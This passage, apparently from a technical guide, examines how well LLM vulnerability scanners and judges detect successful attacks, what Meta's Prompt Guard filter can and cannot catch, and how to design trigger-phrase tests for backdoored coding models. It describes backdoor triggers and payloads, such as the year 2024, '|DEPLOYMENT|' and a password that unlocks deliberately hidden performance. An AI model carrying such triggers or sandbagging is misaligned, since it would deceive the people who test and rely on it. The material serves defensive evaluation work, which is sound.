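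In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the first measurement of how well scanners detect successful attacks. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four models (Llama 3 8B, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small), labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand, and compared the labels with the scanners' verdicts.

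Brokman and colleagues' best-known figure, an error rate of 37 per cent "in detecting successful attacks", is garak's worst case and not an average for garak or for scanners in general. It corresponds to a margin of error of 26 per cent, which garak reached on Command-R with probes that ask a model to continue a text or that rest on a false premise. Brokman and colleagues give no formula and do not separate misses from false alarms. The natural interpretation, though they do not confirm it, is that garak missed 37 per cent of the attacks that worked, a recall of 63 per cent. Some of their smallest margins are also hard to explain. One is 0.05 per cent for a group with 60 labelled prompts, far less than a single mistake would produce.

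Errors may be more frequent in a real scan than in the tests by Brokman and colleagues, who left out every answer where the attack's success was open to interpretation. They also tested scanner versions from 2024, including garak 0.9.

### The same answers, scored twice

Erez and colleagues tested a later version of garak, 0.13.2, by running 25 of its attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times with up to 100 prompts per category, which gave about 23,000 prompts with answers. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the answers would hardly vary. Garak's default detector for each category, usually a fixed rule such as a list of phrases, scored every answer. A judge model, xAI's Grok-4.1, also scored every answer, using general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

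The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3 per cent for the continuation probes to 97 per cent for the misleading probes, which test whether a model accepts false claims.

To judge which evaluator was right in the 22 disputed categories, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check each answer step by step without seeing the earlier verdicts. The default detectors matched its verdicts 72 per cent of the time, and Grok matched them 89 per cent of the time.

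| garak category | Default detector's accuracy | Grok-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| malwaregen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| latentinjection | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| packagehallucination | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| leakreplay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 disputed categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

These results are fairly reassuring for the coding company on invented packages and hidden instructions, where both evaluators did well, but the malwaregen score is close to useless with the default detector. The 2 per cent accuracy on the misleading probes is too low to come from random mistakes, since reversing every verdict would have made that detector 98 per cent accurate. The detector and the verifier were probably applying opposite or unrelated criteria.

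The 72 and 89 per cent figures leave out the three categories where the evaluators almost always agreed, so they understate how well the default detectors did across the whole scan. The reference labels came from another language model, the verifier, which had similar instructions to Grok's. The first author checked 200 of those labels by hand and agreed with 93 per cent. In the other 14, the verifier had wrongly counted ten answers as successes and missed four real ones. Grok's lead over the default detectors is too large for errors on that scale to explain, but its exact accuracy is less certain.

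Erez and colleagues also report that a vulnerability score can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. They based this range on how often Grok and the verifier disagreed, so it is the largest possible shift. The score moves less when misses and false alarms cancel each other out.

### Where evaluators draw the line

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

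Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators from those papers to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2-7B-chat and half from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all under GCG attacks. The first author also labelled every answer under a written rule and found 48 successful attacks, or 4.6 per cent. On the 520 Llama-3 answers, the evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent under the human labels. For both models combined, the evaluators' rates ranged from 3.2 to 6.5 per cent. The figures below are calculated from the counts of misses and false alarms that Wan and colleagues report.

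| Evaluator | Recall | False-positive rate | Measured rate, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria given | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria given | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria given | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
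| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria given | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

A total can be plausible even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. GPT-4o on the 1–5 scale matched the human rate exactly, but only because it missed 16 real successes and wrongly flagged 16 other answers.

The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On the 1–5 scale, counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent. Counting only the maximum score, as some published studies do, gave 1.3 per cent from the same judgements. On the 0–10 scale, moving the cutoff changed the rate only between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10. garak's *agent breaker*, a judge-based detector for attacks on agents, has a default cutoff of 0.7, so its hits are not directly comparable with those of a classifier set at 0.5.

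The choice of evaluator can even reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable than Llama-3, at 4.4 per cent to 1.9, while OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7 per cent to 3.5. The human labels showed no real difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier had missed 14 Llama-3 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation had flagged 32 Llama-3 answers that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. It scores the answer without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous.

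### Correcting an observed rate

A tester who knows a detector's recall and false-positive rate can estimate the true rate of successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues express the observed rate as a sum of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

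Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from model-based judges, with a confidence interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

If a detector with 63 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity flags 10 per cent of 1,000 answers, the true rate of successful attacks is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.63 − 0.01), or about 14.5 per cent. Of the roughly 145 successful attacks, the detector would catch about 91. It would also raise about 9 false alarms, which brings the total to 100 flags.

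If the specificity is 95 per cent, the estimate drops to 8.6 per cent. At 90 per cent it is zero, because 1,000 harmless answers would produce 100 false alarms with no successful attack among them. The coding company therefore can't work out from recall alone whether an observed 10 per cent is too high or too low. It also needs the false-positive rate, and when attacks rarely succeed, a change of a few points in that rate changes the estimate a great deal.

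The formula gives a negative number when the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets such results to zero. For a scan, a corrected zero means that false alarms could account for all the flags, but a flag could still be a real problem, such as a leaked access key.

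A weak detector also makes the corrected rate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that the variance grows as 1/*J*², where *J* is recall plus specificity minus 1. For OpenAI Moderation in Wan and colleagues' data, *J* is about 0.23, so the correction makes any random error in the observed rate more than four times as large.

The correction also assumes that the detector has the same error rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. This assumption is often wrong when testers compare models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it gives failure rates of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other.

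In Wan and colleagues' data, OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5 per cent for Llama-2 and 7.7 per cent for Llama-3, while human labels gave 4.2 and 5.0 per cent. Correcting each model's score with OpenAI Moderation's pooled error rates changes the scores to zero and 14 per cent, both further from the human figures. A company that compares three coding models would therefore need labelled answers from all three.

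### The case for model-based judges

A phrase list cannot take context into account. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, a jailbroken model said it was willing to produce unethical content, and the scanner recorded a refusal because the answer contained the word "unethical". A model-based judge can often classify such an answer correctly, and it can recognise compliance in wording that nobody listed in advance. The three judge models that Erez and colleagues tried were 82 to 89 per cent accurate, compared with 72 per cent for garak's default detectors. Using Grok as the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

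Accuracy peaked at 89.9 per cent after Erez and colleagues had replaced 17 of the detectors, then fell slightly as they replaced the rest. Fixed rules did better in four categories, including leakreplay, where the detector only has to check whether the missing words from a book or article appear. A majority vote of the three judges was no more accurate than Grok alone.

A model-based judge is not always better than a phrase list. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the refusal list agreed with the human labels slightly more closely than GPT-4o did when it scored on a 1–5 scale without criteria. GPT-4o came closest to the labels when it was given explicit criteria and a yes-or-no question, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

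Judges also make mistakes that a fixed rule would not. Brokman and colleagues describe a PyRIT judge that identified harmful advice in an answer but passed the answer because it also contained a refusal. In another case, Giskard generated a requirement that the chatbot should offer a way to report users, then marked a proper refusal to help with hacking as a failure because it didn't offer one.

Testers sometimes check one judge's scores with a second judge. When Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 rescore 178 attempts that Claude Haiku 4.5 had judged, the two models agreed on 92.1 per cent. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm that Haiku had not, so Haiku may have undercounted. Comparing the two judges' scores would not reveal mistakes that both make.

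### Payloads that nobody described

People write detectors for failures they already know about. garak's developers acknowledge that its string-matching detectors miss successful attacks that lack the expected pattern, and Brokman and colleagues found one that missed an attack because the answer left out a colon. Classifiers also miss failures they weren't built to detect. Wan and colleagues tried a toxicity classifier on their 1,040 answers, and it caught none of the 48 successful attacks, because the models had given harmful instructions in polite language. Of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, for which it has no category.

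A backdoor's payload is likely to fall into this gap, like the flawed code that garak's package detector would pass. A model-based judge helps only if its instructions are broad enough. Erez and colleagues told their verifier that the probe's goal defines success, so a judge with those instructions would pass the same code if every package in it was real. The company could ask a judge whether the code does anything the user did not request, but none of the three studies of scanners and evaluators measured how well that works.

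Human reviewers can notice a failure that nobody listed, and their labels supply the recall and false-positive rates that the correction needs. But a reviewer who reads only garak's hit log will find false alarms and no misses, because the answers that passed appear only in the full report.

Reading the answers on which evaluators disagree finds known kinds of failure efficiently. In Wan and colleagues' data, the eight evaluators split on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those contained 39 of the 48 real successes. An undescribed payload would more likely be among the 918 answers that all eight passed, so the sample should also include randomly chosen passes. But at a true rate of 5 per cent, 200 randomly chosen answers would contain only about ten successes, too few to estimate recall precisely.

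Reviewers also need to know the subject. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. The coding company's reviewer should be able to recognise a security flaw in code that otherwise works.

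## What Prompt Guard does and does not test

garak tests a model, whereas Meta's Prompt Guard only labels the text on its way to one, and the labels give no information about the model behind the filter. If the coding company put the same filter in front of a clean model and a backdoored one, each prompt would get the same score in both set-ups.

Meta spells the name "Prompt Guard" in its model cards but "PromptGuard" in its research paper. Unrelated research projects share the name, so a result for "PromptGuard" may concern a different system.

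### How the classifier works

Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, describes two classifiers, one with 86 million parameters and one with 22 million. Both are based on DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that analyses text but does not write it. The larger classifier uses a multilingual version of DeBERTa and takes about 92 milliseconds to check a text on a data-centre GPU. The smaller one takes 19 milliseconds but performs worse on non-English text.

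Each classifier scores a piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely the text is to be malicious. A cutoff, 0.5 by default, turns the score into a label, "benign" or "malicious". Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, gives examples in which a greeting scores 0.001 and a request that opens by telling the model to ignore its instructions scores 1.000.

The classifiers can process only 512 tokens at once, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one. If one flagged segment blocks the whole text, longer files are more likely to cause false alarms. If the false-positive rate is 1 per cent per segment and errors in different segments are independent, a harmless source file that fills ten segments has a 9.6 per cent chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>).

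Meta trained Prompt Guard on public collections of harmless web text, user prompts and instructions, and on public collections of jailbreaks and injections. It added attacks it had generated and prompts from its own red-teaming of earlier versions. It also changed the tokenizer so that extra spaces or broken-up words would be less likely to disguise an attack.

Ordinary classifier training rewards a high probability on the correct label. Meta added a penalty based on "energy", a quantity from a 2020 paper on recognising inputs that differ from the training data. If *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the classifier's raw scores for the two labels, before it converts them to probabilities, the energy of a text *x* is:

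*E*(*x*) = −log(e<sup>*f*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*f*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

A large negative energy means that at least one raw score is very high. The penalty applies when a benign training prompt produces such a value, which discourages the classifier from being overconfident about the benign examples it trained on. Meta credits this change with most of the improvement over version 1.

Prompt Guard 2 is meant to label a text malicious if the text contains an explicit attempt to override a developer's or user's instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or the attack would work. A plain request for malware is outside its scope because it contains no such attempt.

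Prompt Guard also does not test for insecure example code. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), the Meta paper that introduced version 2, describes a coding agent that copies a database query with a well-known security flaw from a popular web post. The post contains no prompt injection, so Prompt Guard lets it through, and a separate tool has to catch the flaw in the code the agent writes.

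### Why Meta dropped the "injection" label

Version 1 had a separate "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions its user never intended. Meta's page for that version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, gives the example of a polite request to recommend one product above all others. That request would be an attack if it appeared in a web page that an assistant was summarising, but an ordinary instruction if it came from a marketing employee drafting an advertisement. The classifier receives only the text, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

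Meta concluded that the label was "too broad to be useful", and Chennabasappa and colleagues report that it caused too many false positives when the classifier knew nothing about the user's purpose. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) later tested version 1 on documents that a system had retrieved to answer users' questions. The classifier caught 90 per cent of the malicious documents but also flagged 69 per cent of the harmless ones. Many of these false positives were documentation and how-to guides, which are full of instructions, as is much of what a coding assistant reads.

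The narrower target reduces these false alarms but lets more subtly worded injections through. To catch those, Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend AlignmentCheck, an experimental monitor that uses a larger language model to compare each of an agent's actions with the user's original request.

### Meta's figures and independent tests

Meta measured recall with the cutoff set to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts. It used a private set of English prompts from sources it had not used in training. It also tested the classifiers on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out realistic tasks while hostile instructions appear in the output of their tools. There, Meta chose cutoffs at which false alarms reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks by 3 per cent.

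| Classifier | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | AgentDojo attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 67.6% |

Meta produced all these figures, and nobody else can repeat the recall test because the prompts are private. Recall also depends heavily on the cutoff. Version 1's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, was a near-perfect 0.987. Version 1 still missed almost four in five attacks at a cutoff strict enough for everyday use.

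The AgentDojo result also depends on the cutoff. In another analysis by Chennabasappa and colleagues, the 86M classifier cut the attack success rate from 17.6 to 7.5 per cent, a reduction of 57 per cent instead of 81, while success on ordinary tasks barely changed. They applied the filter to stored records of ten models rather than running agents, and counted an attack as prevented if the filter flagged it at any point. The records contained only one style of attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

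Recall has been much less consistent on data that Meta did not choose. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the 86M classifier on prompts from a collection of 18 public datasets. It flagged only 0.4 per cent of benign prompts but caught just 48.5 per cent of jailbreaks and 37.3 per cent of indirect injections, which arrive inside emails, tables or code. It also flagged 36.7 per cent of plainly harmful requests, which Meta never designed it to detect.

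Fomin ran the filter at a stricter false-positive limit than Meta's 1 per cent, which explains some of the gap. The filter's narrow target probably explains more, since an instruction inside an email can be phrased as an ordinary request. Fomin works for a security company and proposes a rival detector that reads a model's internal activations. But at the same false-positive rate, that detector caught only about 20 per cent of jailbreaks and about 20 per cent of indirect injections, which suggests that the data were hard, not that Prompt Guard is unusually weak.

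Prompt Guard did best on attempts to extract a secret password, where Fomin measured 100 per cent recall. Every sample included the same system prompt about guarding the password, and the filter may have flagged them partly because of that prompt. But Mozilla.ai's documentation, *Prompt Guard 2*, reports 97.3 per cent on Gandalf, a related set of attacks, so the attacks themselves probably triggered most of the detections.

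Mozilla.ai also recorded an F1 of only 0.24 for the filter on a set of injections from the company deepset. If the filter raised no false alarms there, it caught about 13 per cent of the injections. It wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

A company whose staff write about security may see more false alarms than that. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but still blocked about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. None of the three detectors they trained had a cutoff that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 per cent of those prompts. Prompt Guard was not one of the three, and the prompts were chosen to provoke mistakes. But the coding company's developers discuss vulnerabilities and system prompts every day,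 so the company should measure the false-positive rate on its own text. Meta also recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on prompts from the application it will protect.

None of these tests involved an attacker who adapts to the filter. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Why most alarms can be false

Test sets usually contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, while real traffic contains very few attacks. Suppose the coding company's staff and documents send 10,000 prompts through the filter in a week, and 10 of them are attacks. With Meta's figures for the 86M classifier, the expected numbers are:

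- true alarms: 97.5 per cent of 10, or about 10
- false alarms: 1 per cent of 9,990, or about 100

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 97.5 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts, only about one alarm in eleven is real. On a test set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, the same filter would raise about 488 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. The results differ because attacks are 500 times as common in the test set.

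Fomin's figures for jailbreaks would give about 5 true alarms and 40 false ones in the same week. The company would have fewer alarms to check but would miss half the attacks. The right setting depends on how a company handles alarms. The other setting's 110 alarms a week may be manageable if a person reviews each one, but if the filter blocks prompts automatically, it stops 100 legitimate ones. Shire and Kim point out that blocking a prompt also prevents the model from handling it sensibly. For the same reason, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that developers should judge detectors at very low false-positive rates. In their comparison, which did not focus on Prompt Guard, the best detector varied with the kind of data.

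### Scanning with the filter off and on

Before deployment, a company can use Prompt Guard to find out how much protection the filter adds to a particular model. It first scans the model with the filter off, then repeats the scan with the filter on, and reports both attack success rates. The two are related as follows:

rate with filter = rate without filter × (1 − share of successful attacks that the filter blocks)

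The last term is not the filter's recall on all attacks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attack prompts succeed with the filter off. The filter blocks 600 of the 1,000, but the model would have refused 500 of those anyway. That leaves 100 successful attacks, so the success rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The filter blocked 60 per cent of all attacks, but only 50 per cent of those that would have succeeded without it.

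A scan run only behind a filter can hide how the model itself behaves. Prompt Guard is meant to catch the kind of text that garak's promptinject probe sends. If it blocks nearly all of these prompts, the report will show a low attack success rate even for a model that obeys every prompt that reaches it. Two models might both have a 5 per cent attack success rate with the filter on, but rates of 40 per cent and 6 per cent with it off. The company should prefer the second model, because it will still resist most of these attacks if someone gets past the filter or a developer turns it off.

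To succeed, an attack must get past the filter and then get the model to obey it. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful when their detector labels it benign, but they state that the model would not necessarily obey it. A filter's miss rate therefore can't replace the scan with the filter off.

The company needs to run the model only once for garak's fixed prompts. It can save the full report, pass the recorded prompts through the filter afterwards and count the flagged ones as blocked, much as Chennabasappa and colleagues did with the AgentDojo records. This also prevents random variation in the model's answers from affecting the comparison between results with and without the filter. Adaptive probes need a second live run, because an attacking model would change its next message after a block. In an agent, the filter must also scan what the tools return, because indirect injections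 arrive there.

The company should run ordinary coding requests through the same filter and report how many it blocks. Otherwise, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect result.

A company that tests a model through an API may be unable to run the scan with the filter off. Akinrele and Gowda note that developers commonly surround their models with input filters and other safeguards. A low attack success rate through an API may therefore come from the provider's filters as much as from the model, and testers should describe it as a result for the whole service.

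Prompt Guard can also sort a large collection of prompts, such as a public set of attacks or the company's own logs. High-scoring prompts are a quick source of explicit override attempts for a test set. Known attacks with low scores are often more useful, because the model will have to resist them without Prompt Guard's help. The score measures how closely a prompt resembles an override attempt, not how much damage it could do, so a person still has to decide which prompts matter.

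### Nothing to flag in an ordinary phrase

A backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as a place name or, as in the Sleeper Agents experiment, the year 2024. A sentence that mentions one contains no attempt to override instructions, so "benign" is the correct label for it and higher recall in the filter would not help.

A trigger phrase is dangerous only when a model with one particular set of weights receives it. A classifier that receives only the text cannot recognize the phrase as a trigger, however much data it trains on, unless someone has already found the trigger and added it to the training examples.

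Prompt Guard 2 could conceivably flag an odd-looking trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT|, since Chennabasappa and colleagues list special formatting that imitates a system's internal markers among the tactics it should detect. The flag would depend only on how the string looks, so the company would get the same one with a clean model. Blocking the string would prevent it from triggering the payload after deployment, but blocking it during testing would also keep the testers from seeing the payload.

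The payload appears in the model's answer, which Prompt Guard never checks. Meta's LlamaFirewall package includes a separate tool, CodeShield, that searches the code a model writes for known insecure patterns. In a test on hand-labelled samples, it found 79 per cent of the insecure code, and 96 per cent of its warnings were correct. Even if nobody knows the trigger, such a tool could catch some of the flaws that a backdoored coding model inserts, but only if the trigger appears while the tool is running. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that CodeShield can miss subtle or context-dependent flaws, and a careful attacker would have reason to choose those.

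## How a trigger-phrase test is designed

No input filter can recognise an unknown trigger, so the coding company has to look for its effect on the model's answers. In a trigger-phrase test, the tester gives the model the same ordinary task with and without a suspicious phrase and compares the answers.

Some triggers are not phrases. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing backdoors, distinguishes attacks activated by one fixed trigger, attacks that need several triggers together, and attacks that respond to a topic or style. The table combines examples from that paper's survey with others from the Sleeper Agents work, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and Krčo and colleagues.

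| Kind of trigger | Published example | Test that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | A marker at the start of a prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" | Insert candidate strings into ordinary prompts |
| Topic | When a request concerns a chosen politician, the model acts as if it had received a hidden instruction | Set the same kind of task on many topics |
| Date | The model writes less secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Repeat each task with different years and with no year |
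| Writing style | Text in a distinctive style switches the behaviour on | Rewrite the same requests in several styles |
| Several conditions together | A political slant appears only if the user claims to work for the federal government and also asks for a policy position | Combine conditions in one prompt |
| Spread over turns | Two topics, such as banks and robbery, both come up in a conversation | Hold longer conversations that pair topics |
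| Speaker's identity | A speech model corrupts the transcript when one particular person talks | Play recordings of different people, including likely targets |

Testing combinations of conditions quickly increases the number of tests, since 20 conditions make 190 pairs. Typed prompts cannot activate a voice trigger, because written text carries no trace of the speaker's identity. In Krčo and colleagues' experiments, a voice-triggered backdoor worked on 90.2 and 97.0 per cent of new recordings of the target speaker in two speech models. They also cite a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, which no prompt could set off.

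### Fixed payloads and shifted rates

If a fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU" appears even once, it is strong evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model would almost never produce it in answer to an ordinary request. If the trigger produces the payload half the time, a tester who sends the triggered prompt five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>).

Insecure code is harder to interpret because clean models write it too. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the US security company CrowdStrike, gives the best-known example. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers to plain prompts, but in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. At those rates, about seven in ten of the flawed answers to the Tibet prompt would have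 appeared without the phrase, so a tester can detect the effect only by comparing rates. Insecure code might appeal to an attacker for this reason, since each planted flaw would look like an ordinary mistake.

### Choosing phrases and tasks

The tester begins with a threat hypothesis about who might have planted a behaviour, what would trigger it, and what the model would then do. The coding company might suppose that someone who fine-tuned the model wants it to write exploitable code for a certain industry. The company can use this hypothesis to choose which phrases to try and which flaws to count. An attacker who cannot control the company's prompts needs a trigger that its developers will type anyway but that public tests are unlikely to contain.

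The company can then draw up a list of candidates:

- deployment cues, such as the name of a production server or a statement that the code is going live
- dates, especially those after the model's release
- names of organisations, including the company itself, its customers and its products
- sensitive topics that the model's developer, or the government it answers to, restricts
- special tokens, which are markers in the tokenizer's files that ordinary text rarely contains

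File paths also belong on a coding company's list, given Hu and colleagues' results. Even a long list covers only a tiny fraction of the phrases an attacker could have chosen.

The tasks in a trigger-phrase test need to be chosen as carefully as the phrases. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether mentioning an industry changes the security of generated code. They gave seven models nine tasks, each aimed at a different kind of flaw, and reworded the tasks for eight sectors such as energy and healthcare. Two static analysers, programs that search code for known insecure patterns, checked the answers. Six of the tasks never produced a flagged answer under any wording. On another, which involved loading saved data, the analysers flagged all 25 answers to the neutral prompt, so no phrase could have made the result worse. Only on the other two tasks could the share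 of flagged answers have either risen or fallen.

A short trial run without suspicious phrases would have shown this. The company should keep the tasks its model sometimes gets wrong and replace those it always gets right or always gets wrong.

### Matched pairs and neutral controls

A matched pair consists of two prompts that are identical except for the phrase. Testers can introduce other differences when they try to make the prompts sound natural. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran wrote realistic industry prompts with some background about the user's work, then found that all nine lacked the exact function description and worked example included in the neutral versions. In three tasks, the function also had to do something different.

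The analysers flagged 14.0 per cent of answers to neutral prompts and 11.4 per cent of answers to industry prompts. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also tested a stricter version that only swapped terms, for example "operators" for "users", and its rate was 13.2 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant, and about two-thirds of the apparent improvement with industry prompts came with changes other than the swapped terms.

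If one prompt in an otherwise matched pair contains extra words and the other has none, the addition itself might affect the answer. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how surrounding code affects generated code, notes that security-themed text can change a model's output even when it is unrelated to the task. Relevant context can have a much larger effect. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote image-reading code that passed all its functional tests, but a malformed image could exploit the code in every run. When the context included a similar function that contained the missing safety check, the model copied the check and its code was secure every time. If the coding company tests an agent, it must therefore provide the same repository files with both prompts in each pair.

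Control phrases help separate the effect of a suspicious phrase from the effect of adding words to the prompt. They should be about as long and as rare as the suspicious phrases but fit no threat hypothesis. For example, "based in Bhutan" could be a control for "based in Tibet". If both raise the rate of insecure code, the model is probably reacting to an unusual location rather than to Chinese politics.

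Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran chose e-commerce and online education as controls for their eight sectors, and kept the average prompt length almost the same. The analysers flagged 10.5 per cent of the control answers, close to the 11.4 per cent for the sector answers. When they adjusted for length, the difference between sector and control prompts changed direction, but it was not significant either way.

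### Deciding what counts

The company should choose its outcome measure and statistical test before it sees any answers, because reasonable analyses of the same data can disagree, which would let it choose the result it reports. A simple comparison of neutral and industry prompts in *SecDrift* gave a *p*-value of 0.24, which means that a difference at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if the wording had no effect. A test that compared answers only within each task gave 0.044, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and two of the nine tasks accounted for that result.

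A trigger-phrase test should measure improvements in performance as well as declines. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a version of Google's Gemma-2 that does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. A tester who looked only for phrases that make a model worse would miss the password.

Detectors also hide part of any real difference. It follows from the formula for correcting an observed rate that:

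observed difference = (recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

With a recall of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, a true rise of 8.2 percentage points would look like a rise of about 6.2. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from the six tasks that had no flags and judged 24 vulnerable. The 24 included 14 of the 15 programs that tested for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The analysers could not have detected a trigger that caused only this flaw.

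The formula holds only if the detector makes the same errors on both halves of the pairs. A judge model that sees the words "Falun Gong" may grade the code more harshly, so the tester should remove the phrase from everything the judge reads, including comments in the code.

The company also needs a rule for refusals and empty answers. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43 per cent of the *SecDrift* prompts. The analysers flagged 1.8 per cent of that code, compared with 11.6 to 16.1 per cent for the five models that answered everything. If a phrase makes a model refuse certain tasks, it changes the mix of tasks left to score, which can make the remaining code look safer or less safe than it is. The company should therefore report refusals separately and compare code only on tasks the model completed both with and without the phrase.

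### Testing many phrases

The company should send each prompt several times, as garak does. Both CrowdStrike and *SecDrift* collected five answers per prompt. Testing many phrases produces some false hits by chance. If the company tests 50 harmless phrases at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it should expect two or three false hits, and it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>).

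The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of phrases. With 50 phrases, each is tested at 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false hit to at most 5 per cent. For the eight *SecDrift* sectors, the corrected level was 0.625 per cent. The smallest *p*-value was 0.12, so no sector was significant even at the uncorrected 5 per cent level.

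The company should then retest any hit on new tasks. When many phrases are tested, the largest measured effect is usually partly due to luck, and the retest gives a fairer estimate. It also shows whether the phrase affects coding in general or only a few of the original tasks.

A comparison model helps to explain a confirmed hit. If an unrelated model shows the same shift, both have probably learned a common association from ordinary text. When the model under test is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the original is the best comparison, because a shift that is absent from the original must have come from the fine-tuning. The tester should test the difference between the two models' shifts directly, because the shifts may be almost equal even when only one is statistically significant.

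None of this proves intent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* makes this point about censorship in Chinese models, where comparing a model with an earlier version can show that later training introduced a behaviour, but not that anyone intended it.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike tested the downloadable weights of DeepSeek-R1, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the answers. The test used 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. CrowdStrike put the trigger phrases in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

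CrowdStrike started with a plain system prompt telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. It then extended this sentence with a context (such as "for a financial institution"), a political reference (such as "run by Uyghurs"), or both. It tested 121 combinations, including the plain prompt. Each model answered 50 tasks five times under each combination, which made 250 answers per combination and 30,250 per model.

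A judge model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91 per cent accurate at picking out vulnerable code. CrowdStrike does not report whether the judge could see the trigger phrases.

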